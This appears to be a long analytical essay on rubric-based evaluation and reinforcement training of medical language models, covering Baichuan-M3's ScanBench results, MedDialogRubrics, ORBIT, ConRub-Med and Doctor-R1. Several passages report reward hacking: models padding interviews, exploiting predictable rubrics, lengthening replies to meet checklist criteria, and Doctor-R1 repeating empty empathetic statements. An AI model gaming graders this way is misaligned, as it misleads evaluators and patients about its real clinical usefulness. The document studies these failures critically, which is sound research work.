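M3 scored 74.9 for the interview, 12.4 points more than GPT-5.2-High, the next best model. It scored 72.1 for choosing tests and 74.4 for diagnosis, and the developers report that it beat the doctors at all three stations.

The doctors were attending physicians from China's top grade of hospital, each with at least five years of clinical experience. The developers report that the doctors scored more than 20 points below M3 in the interview. An article on *Baichuan-M3* in Neurohive, a machine learning website, gives the doctors' score as 54.6. If every item counted equally, M3 would have covered about 22 of the 29 items in an average case and the doctors about 16.

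The gap is widest on safety, where M3 scored 75.8 for asking about dangers and the doctors scored 40.1. The best of the other models, Qwen3-235B, scored 48.3. Baichuan AI built M3 on a Qwen3 model, according to its own page for users, *Baichuan-M3-235B*. Qwen3-235B may not be the exact version the developers started from, but it is probably the closest model in the published results to M3 before its medical training. The 27.5-point difference between the two models is therefore decent evidence that the training taught M3 to ask more of the safety questions on this kind of list.

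### How the scores change during an interview

The developers also plotted scores against the number of turns in the conversation, leaving out lengths with fewer than 10% of the samples. Most models soon reached 0.7 to 0.8 out of 1 for clarifying symptoms. They differed more in following up possibilities the patient hadn't mentioned. M3 kept improving on this measure as conversations went on, and in longer ones scored nearly twice as high as general models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Its safety score rose to about 0.7, while GPT-5.2-High's stayed around 0.5.

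So M3 benefits more from a long interview than the other models do. A flat curve means a model's later questions repeat earlier ones or cover things that aren't on the checklist. Neither kind of question helps much when a patient's risk is still unclear.

The curves can't show when M3 should have stopped, though. Covered items stay covered, so further questions can raise an interview's coverage but never lower it. A doctor who hears that a man's chest pressure has spread to his left arm and that he is sweating may call an ambulance after three questions. That interview scores about 10% on a list of 29 equally weighted items.

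### Precautions against padding

The developers tried to keep M3 from earning points for empty talk. The interview score excludes content that appears in every consultation and is easy to engineer, such as repeating the patient's age and sex or opening with a stock self-introduction. M3's training also penalised repeated questions.

For the choice of tests they went further and used a weighted F1 score. F1 combines recall, the share of the needed tests that the model ordered, with precision, the share of its orders that were needed:

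F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient needs five kinds of test. A model that orders all 38 kinds has perfect recall, but its precision is 5/38, so its F1 is 0.23. A model that orders four of the five and one unnecessary test scores 0.80. ScanBench's version of F1 gives extra weight to recall of essential tests, but a model still loses points for ordering everything.

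The developers describe no such penalty for needless questions, so the interview score works like recall alone. This seems inconsistent, since needless questions also take up the patient's time.

Applying F1 to the questions would not be enough, however, as two invented interviews show.

| Invented interview | Questions asked | Listed items covered | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
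| Short | 12 | 12 of 29 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Long | 40 | 22 of 29 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The long interview still has the higher F1 score, even though 18 of its 40 questions were off the list. But using F1 means accepting that a good interview covers the checklist's 29 items. If a stricter panel cut the list to 12 items, and the short interview covered 10 of them and the long one 11, the short interview would have an F1 score of 0.83 and the long one 0.42, so the choice of items affects the ranking more than the formula does.

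### Did the doctors miss dangers or skip needless questions?

The doctors' overall score of 54.6 is weak evidence of how well they interviewed. A doctor who asked every critical question and no supplementary ones would score about 51 if all items counted equally, and about 68 if critical items counted double. Both scores are below M3's 74.9, so a short interview with no important omissions could score well below M3.

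The safety score of 40.1 is harder to excuse. If the doctors had mainly skipped unimportant questions, they should have scored higher on safety than overall, but they scored lower. A doctor can reasonably leave out a question about a grandparent's diabetes, but should usually ask a patient with severe back pain about numbness around the groin.

How bad a score of 40.1 is depends on which dangers the checklists include. If the developers wrote each list before the interview, it can't adjust to the patient's answers. An early answer may make a later safety question pointless, but a doctor who sensibly skips that question still loses the point. The other models also scored low on safety, perhaps because they all neglect dangers, or perhaps because only M3 had learned what Baichuan's checklists count as a safety question.

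The test conditions may also have lowered the doctors' scores. The developers don't say how many doctors took part, how long they had or whether they knew that a checklist would decide their score. Doctors need time and patience to ask each extra question, which a language model can generate with very little compute. In a clinic, a doctor can also see that a patient is grey and short of breath without asking. Part of the low score may come from an unfamiliar format, as with the physicians' written replies on HealthBench Professional.

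If ScanBench's patients are as passive as those in M3's training, they also put doctors who begin with "Tell me what's been happening" at a disadvantage, because a passive patient might answer with a single sentence where a real one might give half the history.

### What medical schools found out about checklists

Medical schools had this problem with checklists long before anyone applied them to language models. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, doctors in training and experienced family physicians. The experienced physicians received better overall ratings from the examiners but lower scores on the checklists, probably because an expert recognises a pattern early and then asks the few questions that could prove it wrong, while a beginner works through the list.

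Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) continued the work in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*. They filmed 14 students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 family physicians, each interviewing two standardized patients for 15 minutes. They wanted to find out how experts' interviewing differs from beginners', because OSCE designers had traditionally made no allowance for levels of expertise. With 14 people in each group, one or two unusual interviewers could shift a result. The 1999 study also dealt with psychiatric diagnosis, where a doctor can learn a lot from letting the patient talk. Its findings may apply less to chest pain, for which a few direct questions are standard practice.

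Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings, in which an expert examiner judges the whole performance. The global ratings were more consistent from station to station and matched the candidates' level of training more closely. Giving examiners a checklist did not improve their global ratings. Global ratings made with a checklist and those made without one together explained 72.5% of the variation in level of training, which was not significantly more than either explained alone. This is good evidence about expert judgement, but the examiners were assessing surgical skill, so it applies to history-taking only by analogy.

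Some evidence also favors checklists. In a later OSCE for internal medicine residents in their first four years of training, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with experience at 13 of 27 stations, and ratings alone rose at only one. This doesn't contradict the 1999 result, because these doctors were all still in training. Beginners gain checklist points as they learn to ask more of the right questions, and may start to lose them years later as they learn which questions to skip. ScanBench's doctors had at least five years of experience and may have been at that later stage.

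Global ratings also have a weakness. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a University of Ottawa thesis, acknowledges that generic rating scales are more reliable than checklists but warns that they may represent clinical expertise too narrowly. For instance, an examiner might give a candidate high marks for a warm and confident manner and overlook that the candidate never asked about blood thinners, an omission a checklist would catch.

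A checklist that works tolerably well for doctors who have never read it may work much worse for a policy trained on similar lists. Medical students change their behaviour according to how they think examiners will score them, and M2 similarly learned to exploit predictable rubrics.

ScanBench would be far more informative with a global rating alongside the checklist. Experienced clinicians could read interviews by M3 and by the doctors without knowing who asked the questions, then say which they would prefer for their own patient. If they preferred the doctors' interviews despite the lower checklist scores, that would replicate the 1999 result. The clinicians would have to ignore length as far as possible, and M3's style might still reveal which interviews were its own.

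### MedDialogRubrics: a shorter list of questions

A month before the M3 report, researchers at the Chinese technology company Ant Group published a similar test with narrower criteria for its checklist. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,200 invented patients and over 60,000 "must-ask" items, or about 12 per case, fewer than half as many as in ScanBench.

The researchers used language models to draft the checklist items. For each case, one model proposes several lists, drawing on knowledge from clinical guidelines. A second model scores each list for relevance, completeness, repetition, clarity and agreement with the evidence. A separate check covers fixed requirements, such as including the red flags named in guidelines. If a list scores too low or fails the check, another model revises it and resubmits it.

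Three clinical experts then vote independently on every item, and an item is kept only if at least two of them vote for it. The researchers merge overlapping items and revise the wording based on the experts' comments. But the experts judge one item at a time, and almost any sensible question looks worth keeping on its own, even if nobody would want to answer all of them. The procedure is also better at removing bad questions than at adding missing ones, which an expert could raise only in a comment.

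Gong and colleagues tested four general models. DeepSeek-V3 played the patient, working from a list of separate facts. Whenever an answer contradicted those facts, the system held it back and had the patient model correct it. With this check and stricter instructions, the rate of invented answers fell from 12.9% to 4.9%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a match of about 52% after nine or ten turns. GPT-5 started below 30% at turn four but kept improving and overtook DeepSeek-R1 by turn nine. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B hardly got beyond 30 to 35%, however many turns it had.

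It is unclear what the percentages measure. The plot's caption calls them the precision with which the model's questions match the list, while the discussion treats them as coverage of the list and at one point calls them diagnostic accuracy. If Gemini covered 52% of the items, it missed nearly half of what the experts considered essential, as Gong and colleagues conclude. If 52% of its questions were on the list, it may have covered most of the items and also asked many other questions. The paper also limits interviews to 12 turns but reports GPT-5's best result at 13 or more.

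The scoring has a weakness too. The researchers recommend a majority vote among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 as judges, but two of these were also among the models tested. Compared with human experts on 300 cases, the majority vote reached an F1 of 75 to 79%, which is respectable but leaves many wrong verdicts on individual items.

If the percentages do mean coverage, MedDialogRubrics makes it less likely that long lists alone explain the low scores on ScanBench, because strong models also fell short on a list less than half as long. It can't explain the doctors' low scores, because no doctors took its test. If experienced doctors also failed to ask the questions on a must-ask list, that would need an explanation.

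### Baichuan built the model and the test

Baichuan wrote ScanBench's checklists, trained M3 and ran the comparison with the doctors. The scores may still be accurate, but M3 had an advantage over GPT-5.2-High and the doctors because it had practised on the same kind of list, the inquiry rubrics that came with its simulated patients in training. Baichuan doesn't say whether the same people wrote both sets of lists, or whether the simulator used in training also plays the patient in the test.

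Baichuan AI promises in both the M3 report and its page for users to make ScanBench public, and it describes the release as coming "soon". Outsiders could then check the results, which would be worthwhile because the page for users contains an obvious error. It says M3 improved on M2 by 28 percentage points on HealthBench Hard, but the gain was 9.7 points, or 28 per cent of M2's score.

The company has since claimed higher scores for M4. 杨 reports 79.0 for first visits and 74.7 for follow-up visits, ahead of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and says that more than 150 frontline doctors helped build the test. Their involvement makes it more likely that the items are medically sensible, but it doesn't show that a good interview should include all of them. The company published no doctors' scores alongside M4's.

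According to *Baichuan-M4*, the new test for follow-up visits covers how an illness develops over time, how the patient responded to treatment, and triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), so it is closer to the decisions that protect patients. M4's training also rewarded shorter consultations once their quality was high enough, so the number of questions per interview would be worth knowing. If M4 reached its score with fewer questions than M3, that would be better evidence of skill than the score alone.

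### Counting only the questions that could change the plan

A fairer checklist would include a question only if the answer could change the diagnosis, urgency or treatment. To find these questions, the test's designers could change one answer at a time in a patient's record and ask doctors who haven't seen the checklist whether they would now do something different. They would if the man with chest pressure said that it spreads to his arm, but probably not if he were a plumber instead of a driver.

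The patient's actual answer can be a misleading guide to whether a question was worth asking, so the designers should look at what a different answer would have changed. Most people with a headache say no when a doctor asks whether it came on within seconds. The "no" doesn't change the plan, but the question was still worth asking because a "yes" would have sent the patient to hospital.

The panel would also have to judge each question at the point where the interviewer could ask it. Once the man has mentioned his arm and the sweating, asking about his cholesterol can wait until the ambulance is on its way. A fixed list gives credit for the cholesterol question regardless of when the interviewer asks it.

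A case in the company's announcement of M4 shows how such scoring would work. A user with a painful foot answered ten rounds of questions, including which toe hurt, how long it had hurt, whether he had injured it, whether he had been drinking and whether his uric acid had been high. M4 referred him to a rheumatology clinic for suspected gout, and doctors there confirmed the diagnosis. All five questions would probably pass the test, since an injury, for example, would have pointed to a fracture. A question about fever would probably pass too, because a hot, painful joint with a fever may be infected and need treatment the same day. The announcement doesn't mention one, although the ten rounds may have included it.

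Another experiment would separate the interview from the diagnosis. On ScanBench, M3 diagnoses from its own interview, so its score of 74.4 depends on both what it found out and how well it reasoned. Researchers could give independent doctors either M3's interview or a human doctor's interview with the same patient, and ask them for a diagnosis and a level of urgency. M3's extra questions would be useful if these doctors made better decisions from its interviews than from the shorter human ones.

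Baichuan could settle part of this without a new experiment by publishing the doctors' coverage of critical and supplementary items separately, since its developers have already labelled every item as one or the other. If the doctors asked nearly all the critical questions and few of the others, M3 leads mostly because it is more thorough. If the doctors missed half of the critical questions, their hospitals have reason to worry regardless of how good the model is.

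## ORBIT and ConRub-Med: criteria written by models

Baichuan's rubric generator learned from criteria that clinicians had chosen and weighted. Two research teams have since had general-purpose language models write the criteria instead. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used such criteria to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model with 4 billion parameters, and raised its score on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model using only criteria that three other models agreed on, and reached 39.0.

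ORBIT, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, needed about 2,000 dialogues and no medical textbooks or databases to achieve that gain. It isn't obvious what a small model could have learned from so little data.

### How ORBIT writes criteria for a new case

The dialogues come from public collections of medical consultations that an earlier project had processed. Wang and colleagues cut each dialogue off where the doctor is about to speak, and the policy writes the next reply. As in HealthBench, no patient answers it. The main training set has 2,082 dialogues, and two larger ones have about 8,000 and 28,000.

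To write criteria for a dialogue, the system searches a store of HealthBench conversations and their physician-written rubrics. It retrieves the three most similar conversations with their full rubrics, and 15 individual criteria that seem relevant. DeepSeek-R1 uses these examples to write about 12 new criteria for the dialogue, with weights from −10 to 10.

Under the instructions, DeepSeek-R1 must not copy the examples, and its negative criteria should describe a visible mistake and avoid phrases such as "Fails to". This makes the judge's task clearer but makes omissions harder to penalise. A generated rubric can easily deduct points from a reply that tells the man with chest pressure to wait at home, but less easily from one that never mentions an ambulance. HealthBench's physicians do penalise omissions. One of their rubrics, for a woman with severe mood swings after giving birth, awards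 10 points for advising her to call emergency services if she thinks of harming herself or others, and deducts 10 if that advice is missing.

### The reward and the filters

The judge is Qwen3-30B, a general model without medical training. The reward is the sum of the weights of all criteria that the judge marks as met. ORBIT doesn't normalize this sum, but GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so the policy gets the same update as it would from HealthBench's formula. In the chest-pressure case, both thorough replies that leave out the ambulance therefore still score higher than the reply that only sends the man to hospital.

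Wang and colleagues tested two filters on the training data, and neither raised the final score. The untrained model first writes eight replies to each dialogue, and the judge scores them. One filter drops whole dialogues that the model already handles well, and the other drops single criteria that its replies usually meet. With GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluating judge, the model scored 20.2 without a filter and between 14.5 and 19.9 with one. The mildest filters lowered the score by less than a point, and filtering saved computing time or shortened replies.

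Dropping criteria that replies already meet has the same drawback as M3's retirement of old criteria, and it could be risky for emergencies. If six of the eight replies tell the man to call an ambulance, even the mildest filter removes that criterion. With that filter, the total score fell by only 0.3 points, but the score for emergency referrals fell from 26.2 to 20.0, which is consistent with this worry. The cause is uncertain, because the emergency score also fell, to 21.7, with the mildest filter on whole dialogues, and each figure comes from one training run.

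### Where the points came from

This table gives the main results on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| | Untrained model | ORBIT, 2,000 dialogues | ORBIT, 28,000 dialogues | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 7.0 | 27.5 | 37.3 | 34.5 |
| Emergency referrals | 9.3 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 45.6 |
| Context seeking | 8.5 | 37.8 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Hedging | 12.2 | 32.2 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
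| Health data tasks | 0 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 21.3 |
| Complex responses | 5.1 | 6.6 | 13.4 | 19.9 |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 | 44.6 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 19.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 51.6 |

"Fourfold" overstates the gain. HealthBench subtracts penalties, so a model can earn a fair number of points and still score near zero, and the ratio between two such scores means little. The gain also depends on the procedure. The score of 27.5 comes from training with restarts, in which the team resumed from the best earlier version with more random sampling. In single runs scored by GPT-OSS-120B, the model went from 8.1 to 20.2 with 2,000 dialogues and to 30.2 with 28,000.

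Completeness rose by 37 points and accuracy by 8. With 28,000 dialogues, ORBIT's model overtook Baichuan-M2, which is eight times as large, but stayed behind it on accuracy, health data and complex responses. One would expect this if the small model had learned to say more of what it knew, ask more questions and hedge more often, without learning much medicine.

The training method also makes it hard for the model to learn new facts. Because the policy never reads the criteria, it can earn points for a fact only if it already writes that fact in at least some of its replies. In one example, a clinician asks the model to rewrite the note "patient is depressed" and supply the diagnosis code. The untrained model rewrites the note but omits the code. ORBIT's model gives the correct code, F32.9, and explains when it applies. The untrained model offers the woman with mood swings only sympathy,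 while the trained one also checks for danger and tells her to see a doctor. A model can have learned that depression after childbirth is dangerous and still not mention it unless something prompts it to.

Two of the team's experiments support this reading. In one, the 4-billion-parameter model judged its own replies during training, and its score rose from 7.2 to 13.6, compared with 17.9 when the larger Qwen3-30B was the judge. A good part of the gain therefore did not depend on a stronger judge, although a stronger model still wrote the criteria. In the other, the researchers trained the model to imitate about 2,000 replies by Baichuan-M2 instead of using reinforcement learning. On a sample of 200 test cases, this raised the score by 6.3 points, more than half of ORBIT's 11.1-point gain on the same cases. The difference of 4.7 points could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from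 −1.2 to 10.5.

The new habits made replies longer. In the unfiltered run, average length grew during training from about 560 tokens to 2,288, or roughly 1,700 words. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in communication quality to longer replies and defensive hedging. They consider this acceptable because missing a red flag is worse than being wordy. That is true of any single omission, but the reward favors completeness in every reply, including those to people who have no red flag.

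### Practising on the test's own criteria

ORBIT's example criteria come from HealthBench, and its test set, HealthBench Hard, is part of the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues left out the 1,000 test conversations and used the other 4,000, but the same pool of physicians wrote the rubrics for both. The generated rubrics also resemble the test's in length and weights, and the instructions to DeepSeek-R1 list HealthBench's five axes.

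The researchers looked for leakage and found very few conversations in the store that nearly duplicate one in the test. The criteria overlap much more, because physicians reused similar wording across many conversations. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their result as "generalization to unseen prompts within a common rubric framework". Training on similar criteria is legitimate, but it makes the test score weaker evidence of how the model would do under criteria written by someone else.

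When DeepSeek-R1 wrote criteria without any examples, the trained model scored 10.7, compared with 17.9 with HealthBench examples and 7.2 before training. Leaving out the examples therefore removed about two thirds of the gain from training. The examples didn't have to come from HealthBench. In shorter runs, a store of criteria written by four language models and filtered through pairwise comparisons led to a score of 15.6, compared with 15.3 for the physicians' criteria. It was also about 80 times as expensive.

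The physicians' examples probably helped by making the criteria more varied. Without them, DeepSeek-R1 wrote stock criteria, such as asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and repeated them word for word across many cases. Near-duplicates between cases were 16 times as common as with the examples. Baichuan's developers blamed this kind of predictability for M2's memorised templates.

These experiments make it unlikely that ORBIT's model only learned the style of HealthBench's physicians. They don't rule out that it learned to satisfy checklists in general, because they all score the model on HealthBench Hard. *InfiMed-ORBIT* also claims a gain on InfoBench in its conference abstract, but InfoBench tests instruction following and has little to do with medicine.

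### ConRub-Med: keeping what three models agree on

Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on other medical benchmarks, which helps answer the question that ORBIT leaves open. They trained on 5,166 questions rather than dialogues, and about 90% of the questions were medical. They used no HealthBench criteria as examples.

For each question, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately propose 20 to 30 criteria, guided by a reference answer where one exists. DeepSeek-V4-Pro removes criteria with medical errors and groups those that mean the same thing. A group is kept only if all three models contributed to it. Each question has at most ten such criteria, plus two that apply to every question and cover factual correctness and appropriateness.

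The judge model marks the reply on each criterion: 1 if it covers the point correctly, 0 if it leaves the point out, and −1 if it gets the point wrong. The reward is the average mark minus a penalty for extreme length. A wrong guess therefore scores one point lower than an omission, whereas yes-or-no marking would score them the same and a policy would lose nothing by guessing.

The criteria have no weights, however, so calling an ambulance counts as much as acknowledging the man's worry. The invented chest-pressure rubric has six positive criteria, which makes eight with the two general ones. The reply that only sends him to hospital gets 3/8, or 0.38. The thorough reply that also advises waiting gets 2/8, or 0.25, if the judge marks the advice as wrong on the ambulance criterion and on both general ones. The third mark therefore deals well with dangerous advice, putting these two replies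 in the right order, which ORBIT's reward doesn't do. But it does little about dangerous omissions, since the thorough reply that leaves out the ambulance can still get 7/8, or 0.88.

When all eight replies in a group earn the same reward, a judge compares them in pairs. A preference counts only if it stays the same when the order of the two replies is reversed.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HealthBench Hard | Average of five other medical tests | IFEval |
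|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 53.5 | 82.3 |
| Criteria from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 23.6 | 54.0 | 82.8 |
| Criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 24.0 | 52.2 | 80.6 |
| Criteria all three agree on | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| The same, with three marks | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| The same, with comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 54.3 | 74.7 |

The middle column averages the scores that Zhu and colleagues report separately for five tests, which are mostly multiple-choice and measure medical knowledge and diagnosis. The full method raised the HealthBench Hard score by 32.7 points and the average on these five tests by 0.4. Criteria that the models agreed on helped a great deal on HealthBench Hard, but on the other tests they did slightly worse than criteria from GPT-5 Mini or Gemini alone.

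So the model learned almost no medicine that a multiple-choice test can detect, and scores on HealthBench Hard evidently depend much more on a model's habits than on its knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which helped to write the criteria used to train the small model, scores only 16.0 on HealthBench Hard, less than half the small model's score. Yet on MedXpertQA, a hard medical exam, Gemini scores 46.2 and the small model 17.0. Qwen3-32B, which Zhu and colleagues trained in the same way, beat the small model on all five knowledge tests but scored only 33.2 on HealthBench Hard.

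These results still can't distinguish a useful habit, such as mentioning known danger signs, from skill at meeting checklist criteria, because both raise HealthBench Hard scores and leave exam scores unchanged. The length of the replies suggests a good deal of the gain comes from meeting checklist criteria. Towards the end of training, replies from the full method averaged 4,481 tokens, well over 3,000 words, and replies from the versions with agreed criteria but without the later steps were even longer. The length penalty starts only at 6,144 tokens. Much of this text may not raise the score, since the shorter replies in *Eat Your Precision* met almost the same share of criteria at less than half the length.

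ConRub-Med's rules for criteria probably add to the length of replies. Its reviewing model rewrites or drops any criterion that rewards a reply for not mentioning something. This avoids some confusing double negatives, but leaves hardly anything in the rubric that favours omitting what the patient doesn't need. In HealthBench, by contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues classed 22.5% of criteria as depending on the absence of something.

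The IFEval column, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, is a reason for caution about the last step. The agreed criteria nearly halved this score, and the comparisons for ties restored most of the loss, although they affected only 90 of 15,456 groups. That is a large effect from so little training signal, and each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

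### How far generated criteria are from experts' criteria

Zhu and colleagues had two medical experts rate criteria for 17 questions without knowing where the criteria came from. Both experts found 99.3% of the criteria that models agreed on clinically relevant, compared with 86 to 87% of those from a single model. This is good evidence that requiring agreement removes irrelevant criteria. In a similar check on ORBIT, a physician judged 90.7% of its criteria clinically meaningful.

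Neither check asked what was missing, so a rubric for the man with chest pressure could pass with full marks without mentioning an ambulance.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured omissions, though on general tasks such as chat, coding and science. They collected 1,147 pairs of replies for which people had chosen the better one, and had experts write a short rubric for each task without seeing the replies. A judge model then chose between the replies, once with criteria it had written itself and once with the experts'. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the human choice in 57.8% of pairs with its own criteria and 84.9% with the experts'. For six other models, the gap was 22 to 28 percentage points.

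The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary replies, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. In many, the worse reply was longer or better formatted. But a policy in training also produces replies that look better than they are, so these pairs resemble the ones a training reward has to rank.

Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of what they generated matched nothing the experts had written. Generating more rubrics with the same model didn't help; with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy went from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Results were worst on safety, where judges using generated criteria chose correctly in only 25 to 39% of pairs, which is below chance. Safety here mostly means refusing harmful requests, so the figure doesn't apply to missed emergencies.

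In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a reply that assumes 3% and rejects one that asks. A medical rubric with the same fault would reward a confident diagnosis based on an incomplete history.

In medicine, *ClinAlign* (2026) compared training on physician-edited rubrics with training on the unedited drafts. The edited rubrics produced better models, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench. The researchers then distilled the physicians' edits into general principles and had a model write new rubrics from them. On the same 7,034 questions, these rubrics worked about as well as the edited ones. Physicians' judgement improves the rubrics, but physicians may not need to edit each one.

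### What agreement leaves out

ConRub-Med drops any criterion that one of its models misses, even an essential one. Suppose three models each propose asking about blood thinners in 70% of the cases where it is essential. If they miss it independently, all three propose it in only 34% of those cases, and ConRub-Med drops it in the rest. If they always miss it in the same cases, ConRub-Med keeps it in 70%, but then their agreement is no evidence that the rubric is complete. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models can share errors and that requiring agreement can discard useful criteria that only one or two models propose.

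The three models are likely to omit the same criteria because they work from the same instructions. These list what a thorough answer should contain, including red flags, when to seek care and follow-up, which encourages criteria for escalation and safety-netting. But they don't mention asking the patient for missing facts, as ORBIT's instructions do under context awareness. If all three models treat the list as complete, ConRub-Med's rubrics will seldom reward history-taking, and the reviewing model can't correct this because it only removes or rewords criteria.

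A safer rule would depend on how much harm omitting a criterion could do. Agreement between models is a sensible test for criteria about background facts, where losing a good one does little harm. For red flags and urgent referral, the system could keep any criterion that at least one model proposes and have a clinician check it. In the blood-thinner example, at least one of the three models would propose the question in 97% of cases if they miss it independently. If all three miss a criterion, a clinician would have to write it.

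## Doctor-R1: scoring each question in a live consultation

ORBIT and ConRub-Med reward single replies that no patient answers. *Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, returns to live consultations and gives the doctor model a separate score for each message it sends to a simulated patient. A judge model rates every message on the same eight scales, rather than on criteria that a rubric generator writes for each case. The doctor model has 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

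### One turn of training

The system uses three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One is the policy, another plays the patient, and the third is the judge, which the paper calls the consultation evaluator. The policy must write out its reasoning, then either ask one question or, if it has enough information, give a diagnosis and a recommendation. A consultation can last up to ten turns.

The simulated patient is told to hesitate, show emotion and reveal important facts only gradually. In one example, a frustrated 57-year-old woman with stomach cancer must not mention that she has vomited blood until the doctor model asks a relevant question. At first she complains only of four months of pain. When asked about blood in her stool, she says she has lost weight and vomited blood. The doctor model therefore has to ask about bleeding to find the red flag, but the question doesn't have to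 be exact.

Lai and colleagues discarded 13.8% of the simulated dialogues because the patient did not stay in role. In one, a man with dizziness immediately adopted the doctor's abbreviation for a suspected diagnosis and kept repeating it.

Before each message, the system also searches a store of earlier exchanges that earned high rewards. It shortlists 30 by their similarity to the current situation and their past reward, then reranks and filters them. The best two go into the doctor model's prompt, including the model's own replies. The system continues to use the store after training. Because the evaluator's scores decide what enters the store, any habit the evaluator overrates comes back as an example to imitate.

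In one case in the paper, a 55-year-old woman with heart failure and diabetes had sudden pain behind the breastbone that worsened when she swallowed. The store supplied an exchange about neck pain on swallowing, which steered the model towards the correct diagnosis, an inflamed oesophagus. The same hint could have been dangerous if her pain had come from her heart, and in the printed questions the model does not rule that out first.

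### Eight scores and a veto

The evaluator scores each message from −5 to +5 on every scale.

| Scale | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | 1.0 |
| Medical accuracy | 1.0 |
| Information gathering | 0.8 |
| Faithfulness to a real doctor's reply | 0.7 |
| Completeness | 0.7 |
| Empathy and clarity | 0.5 |
| Humility | 0.5 |

turn reward = (sum of weight × score) / 31

The divisor is the highest possible total, so a perfect message earns 1. But if the safety score is negative, the reward is −1.0 regardless of the other scores. If the safety score is not negative but the reasoning or medical accuracy score is, the reward is −0.75. These rules apply to each message the kind of strict veto that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did not test.

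In one of the paper's examples, the veto lowers the reward from the formula's +0.30 to −1.0. A patient with a slipped disc has severe pain that drugs have not relieved. The model suggests a specialist for steroid injections and asks about numbness or weakness in the legs, but not about bladder trouble or numbness around the groin. The evaluator gives it −3 for safety, which triggers the veto.

That penalty seems fair because the message already recommended a treatment, but another is harder to defend. A patient had had bronchitis for a month, and the model asked whether steam helped and whether the chest felt tight. The evaluator imposed the full penalty because the model had not asked, "before proceeding", which medicines the patient was taking. But the model had not recommended anything yet, and it could have asked about medicines next. Penalising a question because another hasn't been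 asked yet encourages the model to pack several questions into one message.

The evaluator is also inconsistent about this omission. In a third example, the patient is a woman who may have a narrowed kidney artery. The evaluator flagged that the model failed to check whether she was taking a drug that could harm her, but still gave the message 4 out of 5 for safety, and it earned 0.72 instead of −1.0.

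The final diagnosis has its own reward of 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Lai and colleagues don't give a formula for combining it with the turn rewards. If the system simply adds them, two extra questions at 0.7 each are worth more than the correct diagnosis. Their printed formula for GRPO doesn't settle the matter, since it contains only reward scores and no probabilities from the policy. (Baichuan-M3's SPAR instead derives each step's reward from that of the whole consultation.)

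### What the evaluator's prompt rewards

Only the information-gathering scale directly scores the value of a question. The evaluator should give +5 to a message that asks the most critical questions "needed to assess urgency", and −5 to one that asks irrelevant or distracting questions. This is a good instruction because it favours asking the man with chest pressure about his arm over asking about his job. The scale accounts for 13% of the total weight, while empathy and humility together account for 16%.

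The reward can favor a kind but nearly useless reply over a useful question, as two invented replies to the man show. The first asks only, "Does the pressure spread to your arm or jaw?" The second says, "I'm so sorry, that must be frightening. I can't be sure yet what is causing it. How have you been sleeping?" Suppose both score 3 for safety, reasoning, accuracy and faithfulness, and 1 for completeness. The first gets 5 for information gathering and 0 for empathy and humility, so its reward is 0.51. The second gets 1 for information gathering, 5 for empathy and 4 for humility, so its reward is 0.55.

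The reasoning scale has more weight than the information-gathering scale, but the evaluator applies it to reasoning that the patient never reads. A policy could write an impressive list of possible diseases in its reasoning and then ask a routine question. Judging the reasoning can still help, because it may reveal whether a good question was just lucky.

Other scales suit advice better than questions. Completeness requires clear next steps, which a message that asks one question can hardly give. The description of the top safety score mentions explaining limitations, so a disclaimer could help to earn it. The description of the lowest lists wrong diagnoses, specific medicines and harmful treatments, but not failing to send someone to hospital. The evaluator did penalise omissions in the examples, but the prompt doesn't require it to. Faithfulness compares the message with a real doctor's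 reply, which may no longer fit once the simulated conversation diverges from the real one.

Lai and colleagues saw some reward hacking early in training, when the policy repeated empathetic statements that contained little information. They read about 50 high-scoring dialogues a day and adjusted the weights and the veto in response. They report that later reviews confirmed that the fix worked, but give no figures.

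### Half a litre of blood

The paper's longest case shows how this kind of scoring can favour thoroughness over speed. A 35-year-old man who stopped his tuberculosis treatment has coughed up about 500 mL of blood, but at first he mentions only a cough.

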